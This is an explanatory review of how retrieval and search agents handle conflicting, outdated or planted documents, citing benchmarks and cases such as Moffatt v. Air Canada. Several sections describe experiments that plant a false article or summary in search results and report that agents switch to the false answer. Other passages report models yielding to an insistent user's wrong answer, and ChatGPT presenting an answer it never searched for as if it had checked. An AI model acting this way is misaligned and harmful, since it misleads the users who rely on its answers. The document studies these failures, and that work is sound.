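A company's private vocabulary can lead an assistant to misread both staff notes and customers' questions. Suppose the shop's staff write "final" on the last pair in a size, and customers can return those pairs like any others. In most shops, "final sale" means no returns. An assistant that gives "final" that meaning in a stock note may refuse a valid return, which is memory override over the meaning of a single word. An assistant that has read the shop's glossary may make the opposite mistake and think a customer who asks about a "final sale" means the last pair in a size, when the customer means a sale with no returns.

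Jargon also affects the search, because a query about the last pair in a size may miss notes that contain only the word "final". Sun and colleagues suspected that jargon held back embedding search, but they didn't measure this effect separately.

Limits on access can hide a conflict from a company assistant. The assistant should retrieve only documents that the person asking is allowed to read. If the new returns policy is in a folder for managers, an assistant answering a sales clerk will find only the old one, and nothing in its context will show that a newer one exists. But with wider access, the assistant might offer customers an exception that only a manager can approve.

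### Do models notice a conflict or a gap?

Once conflicting documents are in the context, the model still has to notice that they disagree. Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this at China Mobile, a telecom operator, in *EnterpriseRAG* (unrelated to EnterpriseRAG-Bench). They built 983 cases from 491 real questions in Chinese from company logs, in fields such as energy, medicine and law. Each case combined retrieved documents with detailed instructions about the answer, an average of 8.4 per question. The documents contradicted one another in 309 cases and lacked the evidence for an answer in 227.

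None of the 13 models recognised even half of the conflicts. DeepSeek-R1 recognised the most, at 44.3%, and GPT-4.1 the fewest, at 18.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best at declining to answer when the evidence was missing, doing so in 42.7% of those cases, but it recognised only 26.9% of the conflicts.

Some cases included written instructions for handling evidence, such as what to do about a contradiction. All 13 models recognised conflicts more often in the 113 cases with instructions than in the 193 without. When evidence was missing, the instructions made a statistically significant difference for only two models. Miao and colleagues suggest this is because a contradiction is visible in the text, whereas a model has to judge for itself whether the evidence is sufficient.

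The comparison was not randomised. Legal questions had about twice as many instructions of this kind as financial ones, so the two groups of cases may also have differed in subject and difficulty. Because the graders judged written answers, a model that detected a conflict but chose one side without mentioning it would probably have counted as missing the conflict. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models mentioning conflicts they would otherwise have left out, which would still be useful to a company.

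Miao and colleagues constructed 91% of the conflicts by having a language model write passages that contradicted the genuine ones. The models recognised the 27 natural conflicts (36.0%) about as often as the constructed ones (32.2%), but 27 cases are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. All 13 models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

The abstention scores are far below the 100% in EnterpriseRAG-Bench. The newer model used there may be one reason, and the questions and grading may be another. Many of China Mobile's questions concerned law, medicine or the wider world, so the models could often answer from parametric knowledge. Under the grading instructions, any such answer was a failure, even if it was true. The score therefore measures how often models stayed within the documents, and a low score doesn't mean the remaining answers were false.

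### When the old version is the right answer

A superseded document can still be the correct source. A customer who bought shoes in December, just before the shop changed its 30-day limit, may still be entitled to the old limit. In EnterpriseRAG-Bench, only the latest value counts as correct, but *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also includes questions about earlier values. It simulates 30 workplace projects in which colleagues share results, find mistakes and send corrections. Its collection of 7,140 records includes messages, notes, slides and images, and keeps every earlier version.

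For each of 1,613 questions, an embedding search retrieved 10 or 50 records, and the model received them in chronological order. Cross-source questions required choosing between records that disagreed, while temporal questions concerned the value at a particular time or its history of revisions. The table shows the accuracy of three of the ten models with 10 records and then with 50:

| Model | Finding a stated fact | Cross-source conflict | Temporal conflict | Unanswerable |
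|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.5% → 77.6% | 36.3% → 55.2% | 32.5% → 56.1% | 65.5% → 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.9% → 78.0% | 28.8% → 46.7% | 30.2% → 54.2% | 87.4% → 74.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63.1% → 73.9% | 22.6% → 35.8% | 20.3% → 38.7% | 75.9% → 71.3% |

Poor retrieval causes part of the difficulty. The search found only 41.3% of the evidence the questions required when it returned 10 records, and 57.0% when it returned 50. With 50 records, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose by 10 points on stated facts, 19 on cross-source conflicts and 24 on temporal conflicts, which suggests that missing records had hurt the conflict questions most.

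With 100 records, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall accuracy rose again, from 68.0% to 75.9%, while the small Qwen3.5-2B's fell from 25.0% to 22.2%. The number of passages that produces the best answers may therefore depend on how well a model can read a long context.

Adding more records had a mixed effect on scores for unanswerable questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost almost 13 points, perhaps because a larger set is more likely to contain a record that nearly fits. Lee and colleagues made some of these questions by changing one name or condition in an answerable question, so near misses were common. Gemini's high score with 10 records may also reflect a general tendency to decline to answer. On answerable questions about what the evidence implied, it scored 34.5%, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

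Models made some errors even though the right value was in the records. In one project, a team moved a deadline from 8 p.m. on 1 September to 6 p.m. on 2 September. A model gave the current deadline correctly, but when asked for the previous one, it gave the new deadline again. The simulation had invented the dates, so this error can't have come from what the model learned in training.

In another project, a revised memo corrected an interview count from 43 to 34 and added a new row with the value 23, while a separate note still gave 32. When asked about the new row, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the corrected interview count, 34, instead of 23.

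Always using the newest value would have produced the same wrong answer about the earlier deadline. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), ten agents searched scanned US Treasury records under a more careful rule. When several documents reported the same figure, the agents were to use the latest revision unless the question specified an exact date or document. Even this rule doesn't quite cover a question about "the deadline before the change", which specifies neither.

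MMEnterprise-Bench uses simulated records, and a language model graded the answers. Access rules determined who took part in which conversations, but every model searched the whole collection, so the results don't cover cases where an assistant lacks permission to see a correction.

### The right statement beside the wrong year's

Seekr, an AI company, tried to separate errors in finding the right document from errors in using it, in a study that Sugue (2026) reported in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*. Ben Faircloth, who leads AI strategy and research at the company, gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B 80 questions about the US Treasury's financial statements. The models answered under three conditions:

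| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Results of a search across all statements | 37.1% of answered questions | 30.4% of answered questions |

The models had the correct statement in both of the first two rows, so retrieval can't explain the difference between them. Seekr used attribution, a method of tracing which source influenced an answer, and found that models sometimes appeared to rely on a neighbouring year's statement.

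The drop is eight questions for Llama and four for Qwen, so its exact size is uncertain. The much larger drop in the last row happened mostly because the search selected the wrong statement. Those percentages also leave out questions the models didn't answer, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. Both models date from 2024, and Seekr did not claim that the error rates would hold for other models or businesses.

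Seekr also has a commercial interest in the result. The study argues that accuracy scores alone can't reveal this kind of error, and the company offers a feature, described in Seekr's *Context attribution*, that identifies which retrieved sources influenced an agent's response. The claim that models relied on the wrong year's statement depends on that feature, though the comparison between the first two rows doesn't.

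Researchers outside the company have described a similar problem. *FinRank* (Mansouri, Saad and colleagues, 2026) notes that similar facts recur in a firm's filings from one reporting period to the next, so an answer can give the right number but rely on the wrong filing. If the shop had kept the same limit for two years, an assistant using last year's policy would answer correctly until the limit changed. An accuracy test run before the change would not reveal that the assistant was using the wrong document.

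### Air Canada's two answers

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. The chatbot said that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, as long as they did so within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which said that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the reduction.

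In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. The tribunal said a customer had no reason to know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. It also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, finding that the chatbot was part of the website and that the company was responsible for all the information there.

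The decision does not establish what went wrong technically. The tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, so it is unclear from the decision whether the system used a language model or retrieved any documents. The reply could have come from an outdated script, a superseded policy page, a passage separated from its exception, or a model's general knowledge of how airlines handle such requests. To find out, an engineer would need the text available to the chatbot when it replied and a record of how it produced the answer.

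## Do research agents follow the evidence or confirm their first guess?

Research agents usually produce the kind of record that was missing in Moffatt's case, a log of each query, its results and often the model's reasoning between searches. Researchers can look through the log for the step where a wrong answer first appeared.

A belief held before the search can shape every one of those steps. The shop's agent, expecting 30 days, may search for that number, open the old page and stop without running a search likely to find the 14-day policy. But it could also start with the same guess, notice that the page is a year old, and look for a newer one.

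Most of the evidence on what agents do comes from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require long web searches. BrowseComp-Plus pairs 830 of them with a fixed library of about 100,000 documents. For each question, human annotators labelled an average of about six documents as helpful, including about three gold documents.

### Answering without a search

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports how six models did on BrowseComp with no search tools. Each model had four attempts at a question, and the question counted as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has probability $p$ of being right on each attempt, then

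$$\text{pass@4}=1-(1-p)^4$$

so a question that the model gets right one time in ten counts as solved 34% of the time. By this generous measure, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions from parametric knowledge alone, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4%. With search tools, their scores rose to 73.0% and 69.8%. A developer who saw only the final scores would think the two agents searched about equally well, although search added 49.4 points for DeepSeek and 28.5 for MiniMax.

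To remove this head start, annotators wrote 335 new questions, each depending on at least one obscure fact from the previous 90 days. One asks for the title of an eight-minute film released in March 2026, giving clues about its production companies. No model solved more than 2% of the new questions without searching. With search, the average scores of eleven models ranged from 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. DeepSeek v3.2 ranked last on BrowseComp and sixth on the new set.

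The new questions don't seem to be harder for people. Annotators using web search solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, in similar amounts of time. The agents' lower scores suggest that parametric knowledge helped them on BrowseComp. This doesn't show that they misused it, because someone who knows a lot about cinema will also find an obscure film faster. All the agents also relied on one search service, which may cover new and little-read pages poorly.

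### When the supporting pages are missing

The researchers then tested what agents do when a search can't confirm a correct guess. They removed every helpful document from the BrowseComp-Plus library and left only irrelevant pages and pages that looked relevant but didn't help. The agents could search as usual. These are the shares of questions they solved in four attempts:

| Model | No search tools | Search with supporting pages removed |
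|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with a useless search than with no search. *LiveBrowseComp* attributes this to "intrinsic knowledge dependence", meaning agents form guesses from what they already know and search mainly to confirm them.

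Stubborn agents would have kept their first guesses and scored about 26% in both conditions. These agents instead gave up most of their correct guesses. Some may have switched to a wrong candidate from a misleading page, which would be over-compliance. Others may have withheld an answer because they couldn't support it, which the scoring also counted as a failure. For a shop's assistant, withholding an unsupported answer would often be the right choice.

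The instructions may explain part of the drop. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best educated guess and commit to it, while the search prompt for most of the models told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that followed both prompts would guess in the closed-book condition and avoid guessing in the search condition. Researchers would need to use the same prompt in both conditions and count refusals separately to distinguish the effect of the instructions from that of the missing pages.

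### Where the queries come from

The search logs give more direct evidence about guessing. For every model, more than half of the queries contained key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and the share passed 60% late in the search. When a search returned supporting evidence, that evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time.

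A sensible person also searches from hypotheses, so someone identifying an American state from clues about its capitol and governor will think of some states and check them. *LiveBrowseComp* also describes only two origins for the information in a query, the model's reasoning and the retrieved results. It doesn't mention a category for clues taken from the question itself, so a query that only rewords a clue may count as coming from the model.

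*SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does have such a category. It turns a search log into a graph that links each query to the source of its content, which can be the question, an earlier result or, when neither contains the information, the model's prior knowledge. The 100 graphs that people labelled by hand contained 4,109 queries and 656 links from prior knowledge, so at most 16% of the queries included information that the model had supplied without visible support. The two studies used different agents and shared only some questions, and a single agent, MiroThinker, issued about 60% of the labelled queries. Still, the gap between 16% and more than half suggests that the share of guesses depends heavily on what researchers count as a guess.

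The low rate of evidence use also has more than one possible explanation. Several documents may support the same clue, and an agent that has used one has little reason to discuss the others.

Logs of individual searches show that an early guess can help or hurt. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on BrowseComp-Plus using the same search system. GLM 5.1 tended to settle on a candidate and check it, while Kimi K2.6 tried many candidates. One question described a place that borders a region of a neighbouring country. GLM took this to mean the place could be abroad, settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the remaining clues and wrongly answered with a Himalayan bird. Kimi worked through American states until it reached Idaho, and correctly answered "Mountain Bluebird".

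On another question, GLM identified the author of an article in 19 turns, while Kimi spent 90 turns on new guesses and never found the author. Overall, GLM was right on 109 questions that Kimi got wrong, and the reverse was true for 68. GLM committed early but was still the most accurate of the six agents.

An agent's first guess does harm when the agent sticks to it despite contrary evidence. In a case Sang and colleagues describe, an agent running on Qwen3-32B linked a question's clues to Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic without any evidence. It then retrieved facts that contradicted the question's conditions, but kept gathering material about him and gave a wrong answer.

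### Replaying a model's own mistake

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested whether models revise wrong beliefs. To find out what those beliefs were, they asked four open models the BrowseComp-Plus questions without documents and kept each model's wrong answers. They then asked each question again with the wrong answer already in the conversation. In one version, it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, worded as "The answer is" plus the answer. In another, the user claimed to be certain of the answer and asked the model to confirm it.

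The models had no search tools in this part of the study. They received up to 3,000 words of text, including the passage with the correct answer. Each model saw the same passages with and without the old answer, so a difference in accuracy reflects the old answer and the way the conversation presented it:

| Model | Change in accuracy after a confident earlier reply | Repeated the old answer | Change in accuracy when the user insisted |
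|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.0 points | 2.1% | −3.5 points |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −16.1 points | 27.5% | −32.9 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | −1.1 points | 0.6% | −2.4 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 points | 3.0% | −12.6 points |

Three of the four models corrected their errors almost every time they had the right passage. Only Nemotron often defended a confident earlier reply, so a developer can't assume that models generally do this or that a particular model doesn't. In Jeripity Venkata's conversation test, models also usually gave up an earlier answer when a new source contradicted it, but the new source was false, so changing their answers produced errors.

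An insistent user reduced accuracy more, partly because gpt-oss sometimes declined to answer. Of the 468 questions it answered correctly without the old answer in the conversation, it adopted the wrong answer on 19 and declined to answer 34 when the user insisted on that wrong answer. This version changed the speaker and the wording and added a request for confirmation, so the experiment can't show which of these changes mattered. Some of the refusals may have been refusals to confirm a claim that the passages didn't support.

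Earlier answers had much more influence when the passages were on topic but unhelpful. Across the four models, 81.8% of the definite answers with these passages repeated the confident earlier reply. The share fell to 53.2% when the passages helped but lacked the answer, and to 9.2% when they contained the correct answer. Gemma originally declined to answer 383 of the questions with unhelpful passages, but when its old answer was in the conversation, it repeated that answer on 160 of them. For the shop, an early "30 days" in the agent's notes may therefore do most harm when the search has found only pages about gift cards.

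### Finding, opening, revising and finishing

A search agent can also fail before or after it reads the right passage. Pagadala and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 and Nemotron as search agents. Each search returned five results, each with a title and a 500-character preview, and the agent chose which pages to open. It could use tools for up to 20 rounds before the system asked for a final answer.

In some runs, the conversation began with the model's own wrong answer, worded as an uncertain guess. This raised the share of final answers that repeated it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. However, the first 50 pages Qwen3.5 retrieved differed from those of an ordinary run only about as much as two ordinary runs differed from each other. The guess therefore seems to have affected the final answer more than it affected the search. But the model had usually produced the wrong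 answer on its own, so the same guess may have guided its searches in ordinary runs too.

A correct guess raised Qwen3.5's accuracy from 29% to 46% and Nemotron's from 13% to 34%, and both agents also found more of the gold documents. Agents would lose this benefit if a prompt forbade them to guess before searching.

Pagadala and colleagues next intervened at different points in the search, using about 25 questions for each agent. In some runs they put a gold page at the top of the first list of results. In others they put the decisive passage itself into the context before the agent began. With the earlier test of revision, these experiments separate four failures that would look much the same to a customer:

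| Failure | In the shop | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The 14-day policy never appears in the results | With no help, a gold page appeared in 44% of Qwen3.5's runs and 31% to 42% of Nemotron's |
| Opening | The policy is listed, but the agent doesn't open it | With a gold page listed first, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs |
| Revision | The agent reads "14 days" and still answers "30" | Nemotron repeated a confident earlier error in 27.5% of cases when it had the right passage |
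| Completion | The agent reads "14 days" but never gives an answer | Nemotron searched to its limit and returned nothing in 19 of 51 runs that began with the decisive passage |

Supplying the decisive passage raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron, compared with supplying an unhelpful one. Compared with listing the page containing the passage first in the search results, it raised accuracy by 34.7 points for Qwen3.5 and 18.0 for Nemotron, although this second Nemotron estimate is very uncertain. A better ranking can't help an agent that doesn't open the top page. In a separate comparison, returning 20 results per search instead of 5 raised the share of gold documents the agents found by 8.6 percentage points, but raised accuracy by only 0.5 points, well within the margin of error.

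After receiving the passage, Nemotron's main problem was failing to finish with an answer in the required form. When it did give one, it was right in 21 of 26 cases. With the same passages and no search tools, it was right 89% of the time. Removing the tools once it had enough evidence might therefore have helped this agent more than another search.

The numbers from these interventions are rough because they come from few questions. Both agents were also small models, and the library didn't contain competing versions of a company's policy.

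### How much depends on finding the right page

The comparison of six agents by Liu, Mao and colleagues is strong evidence that retrieval matters more than any habit of defending a first guess. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a gold document and others didn't. Agents answered correctly 73.8% of the time when they retrieved one and 2.2% of the time when they didn't. Both rates cover the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the difference.

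The 2.2% may seem low, given that models solved 20% to 44% of similar questions without searching. Some of the gap arises because the closed-book test allowed four guesses and counted any success. An agent that already suspects the right answer can also search for it by name, find a gold document and end up in the successful group. Liu, Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate skill in writing queries from the knowledge that informs them. The 73.8% therefore doesn't prove that agents discovered their answers in the documents, although the 2.2% shows that they very rarely succeeded in these searches on knowledge alone.

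Five of the six agents failed to retrieve a gold document in 52% to 64% of their unsuccessful searches. The sixth, Kimi K2.6, had retrieved one in 52% of its failures. GPT-4o answered only 87.5% of the questions correctly even when given the labelled evidence directly, so better search would not eliminate every error. Nearly a fifth of Kimi's wrong answers differed from the correct one mainly in wording or punctuation.

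In the logs, agents usually found whatever evidence they were going to find early on but kept searching, rather than stopping at one page that supported their first guess. Between 77.5% and 93.6% of all searches added nothing new, and unsuccessful runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, typically made 14 searches per question, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, made 33. Tongyi DeepResearch ended 38% of its runs without an answer, mostly because old search results had filled its context.

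Liu, Mao and colleagues interpret the long searches mainly as a symptom of failure, since an agent that hasn't found the answer has a reason to keep searching. But BrowseComp questions have many clues that can expose a wrong candidate. The shop's question has only one clue, and the old policy appears to answer it completely. Agents may stop too soon much more often on questions like the shop's, or on the web when false pages rank first, than the BrowseComp results suggest.

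### Unsupported knowledge in the final answer

An agent can search widely and still fill a gap in its answer from the model's weights. The SearchAtlas graphs show some of these cases. Sang and colleagues split each final answer into facts, such as names, dates and numbers, and looked for a retrieved source for each one. If they found none, they linked the fact to the model's prior knowledge. A language model did most of this work, and its links agreed fairly well with those drawn by people.

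The method scored 1,350 searches by five agents on three features: whether the evidence formed the expected structure, whether the evidence behind the answer covered the question's conditions, and whether the answer relied partly on unsupported prior knowledge. The combined score ranked a correct search above an incorrect one by the same agent about 84% to 86% of the time.

Prior knowledge predicted errors only when it appeared in the queries that directly supported the answer. On a set of questions with independent conditions, Sang and colleagues raised the rate of correct rankings from 77.9% to 84.0% by including prior knowledge from those queries in the score. When they counted it anywhere in the search, the rate was 77.7%, no better than leaving it out. On a second set of such questions, counting it everywhere lowered the rate from 83.0% to 76.9%. This fits the view that guesses are useful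 for exploring but become a warning sign when the answer depends on them.

The association doesn't prove that prior knowledge caused the errors. An obscure question may both leave gaps in the evidence and make the model's memory less reliable. The graphs also omit any influence that never appears in the log, such as when a model favours one of two pages because that page matches what it learned in training.

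Some answers with unsupported facts were correct. Sang and colleagues examined 100 searches in which the score and the outcome disagreed, and 32 were correct answers with low scores. In most of these, the agent had searched more than it needed to, but in a smaller group it had relied on prior knowledge that happened to be right. An accuracy test would miss the grounding failures in this smaller group.

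### When true news looks false

A model's guess about the current date can also affect how it reads evidence. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it initially had no internet access. Karpathy showed it news articles and images from 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model responded that they were fabricated and accused him of trying to trick it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accepted the date once it had live information.

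Other users have reported milder versions of the same error. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a writer describes asking Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events. The model's reasoning treated the newsletter as fiction because it was set in 2025. A post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, quotes that model's explanation that correct 2025 dates were probably caused by a fault in the user's system clock.

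These are cases of memory override. Some suspicion is reasonable when a model can't check a source, since a user can easily paste in a false article. But a shop's new policy could also look suspicious if it is dated after the model's training ended.

A better-known case from January 2026 had a different cause. Hours after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked four chatbots about the capture. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes ChatGPT's reply, which began "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a search service, also denied the event and suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation.

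The Tow Center for Digital Journalism put the same question to ChatGPT two days after the raid, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly (*AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?*, CJR, 2026). OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center argues that the system had probably failed to start a search the first time. If so, ChatGPT never retrieved the news reports, so it couldn't have rejected them, and it presented a closed-book answer as though it had checked. Perplexity told Wired that its own system had flagged the question as likely fraud, which may have led it to devote less computing power to the answer.

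None of these reports shows how often models reject true news. The LiveBrowseComp results suggest that agents with working search tools don't routinely reject it, since eleven models found 28% to 43% of the answers that depended on events from the previous three months.

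## What happens when search results or tools are unreliable?

Most of the searches described so far ran over genuine documents, but on the open web an agent will also find pages that are mistaken or written to deceive. The software that retrieves documents for an agent can fail too, for instance by searching an old copy of the files or returning half a record. A model can sometimes catch a false page by comparing it with others, but it may have no way to tell that a tool has returned a policy meant for a different customer.

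### One false article at the top of the results

To test how agents handle false pages, researchers need questions that a model can't answer from its training. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) had GPT-5 invent four worlds with their own organisations, laws and news, and write 15,476 articles about them for 77 fictional websites. They dropped any question that GPT-5 got right at least twice in four tries without tools, which left 587 questions.

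Each search returned ten results, and the agent could open any article. In half the runs, Shah and Ozgur put one extra article, written to support a false answer, at the top of the first list of results. All the true articles remained available. One question asks for the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles say $2.5 million. The false article says $8.7 million, cites a study that doesn't exist, and claims that the lower figure came from an abandoned draft.

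| Model | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two smallest models failed almost every question even without the false article, so only the other four say anything about its effect.

The agents could use tools for up to 100 rounds and were prompted to be sceptical and compare sources. Yet GPT-5 made 6.61 tool calls per question with the false article, barely more than the 6.45 without it. On the question about the fine, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure. Shah and Ozgur report that the models' stated confidence stayed high as accuracy fell,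 but they plot the averages without printing the numbers.

People using the same search tool correctly answered 98% of a sample of 50 questions with ordinary results and 93% with the false article, so the articles contain enough evidence to answer the questions. The human figures are less reliable as a comparison with the models, because the participants knew that the world was invented. They also answered each question under both conditions, so they may have remembered some answers.

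Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models accepted the false article because it came first, but they tested no other position. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the position in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, planting false documents in the search results of two open research systems, each running on three different models. The final reports endorsed the false conclusion in 66.2% of cases when the documents were at the front of the results, 65.5% when they were spread out and 64.5% when they were at the back. A single false document raised the rate from 0% to 54.7%, and adding more, up to five in total, never raised it above 61.0%. If other agents behave the same way, moving a false page down the results will help little unless it drops out of them altogether.

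### Do newer models do better?

The six models in Synthetic Web all date from 2025 or earlier. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests several newer ones on 100 tasks. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No true document names the supplier, so the agent has to combine certificates, schedules and arrival records. Two separate sets of records lead to the same answer. In the second condition, the library also contains one ordinary-looking summary that names the wrong supplier.

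| Model | Correct without the summary | Correct with the summary | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

The last column covers only tasks the model had solved without the summary. So the newer models were better at finding the answer but still very easy to mislead. The GPT and Gemini models in the table have successors, which may do better.

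GPT-5.4 searched less with the false summary present, 4.5 times per task instead of 7.1. It retrieved a complete set of records on only 16 tasks, compared with 45 without the summary. When the researchers gave it all the records directly, it solved all 100 tasks, and it still solved 91 when they added the false summary. Much of the harm therefore seems to have come from stopping the search early, though in some runs the agent had already retrieved evidence against the summary and repeated the summary's answer anyway.

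A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score with the false summary from 12 tasks to 28. Telling it to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised the score to between 64 and 67, but those instructions nearly described the trap. In most companies a summary is a sensible place to look for an answer, and an agent that rebuilt every figure from raw records would be slow and make its own errors.

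### Misleading pages that nobody planted

False documents written for an experiment may be more persuasive than what people ordinarily post online. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, therefore built a test, RAGuard, from real discussions. They took 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates, each with a verdict from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and collected 16,331 related documents from the forum Reddit. Eight models judged the claims true or false, with these results for four of them:

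| Model | No documents | One retrieved document | Five retrieved documents | Only misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

All eight models did worse with retrieved documents than without any, although the prompts included a warning that the documents might be irrelevant or wrong. The difference was less than one percentage point for o4-mini.

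The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zeng and colleagues labelled a document misleading if GPT-4, given only that document, judged the claim wrongly. Scores below 50% are therefore partly a result of selecting documents that had already misled a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly agreed with the labels, so they were not specific to GPT-4.

Under the same labelling, 72.5% of the documents in the library were unrelated to the verdict and only 16.4% supported it. RAGuard therefore shows that retrieving from a poor library can be worse than not retrieving at all, but it doesn't show that retrieval generally hurts. People did better with the same documents. In a small study with 64 claims, two people without special knowledge of politics became more accurate when they saw the documents, and two experts were consistently accurate with or without them.

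### What makes a source convincing

A careful reader who finds two conflicting pages can ask who wrote them, what evidence they cite and whether anyone else agrees. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested how features of the text affected five older models, including GPT-4. They collected real web passages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and gave a model one passage for each side. For a passage $p$ that argues "yes" to question $q$, the win rate is

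$$\mathrm{WR}(p,q)=\frac{1}{|P_{\text{no}}|}\sum_{p'\in P_{\text{no}}}\mathbb{1}\,[\,f(p,p',q)=\text{yes}\,]$$

where $P_{\text{no}}$ is the set of passages that argue "no" and $f$ is the model's answer after reading both.

Adding scientific references to a passage or rewriting it in a more objective tone left its win rate about the same or lowered it. The win rate rose when the passage began with an added line saying that the text was about the question. Wan and colleagues conclude that the models relied too much on relevance. However, the researchers left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models could judge the text but usually not the publisher.

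Later experiments that did identify the source found that it affects how often systems are misled. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, false documents attributed to high-authority institutions misled 61.0% of reports, compared with 46.2% for low-authority ones. Format had a larger effect. Documents written like scientific papers misled 61.0% of reports, while those written like social media posts misled 37.5%. The institution made more difference for Google's Gemini Deep Research, whose rate fell from 54% for high-authority institutions to 8% for low-authority ones. *DRNOISE* found that GPT-5.4 followed a false claim less often when it came from an anonymous forum post (54.3%) than from a trade publication (84.0%), but an official audit report was no more persuasive than the trade publication.

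Someone who wants to mislead agents can imitate an institution's name or the format of a paper. A record of past accuracy is harder to fake. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models short scenarios in which two sources disagreed about which of two things was true. One source had been right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. If those records are a fair guide, the two sources err independently and neither answer was more likely beforehand, the probability that the better source is right is

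$$\frac{\tfrac78\cdot\tfrac12}{\tfrac78\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac12}=\frac78$$

so a model should side with that source every time. Zhang and colleagues then swapped the two records and left everything else unchanged. A model that always follows the better record would switch its answer every time, an effect of 100 percentage points. They also measured the effects of two other changes: whether two reports came from separate observations or repeated the same one, and the order of the reports in the text.

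| Model | Identified the better source when asked | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independent evidence | Effect of text order (either direction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 43.7 |

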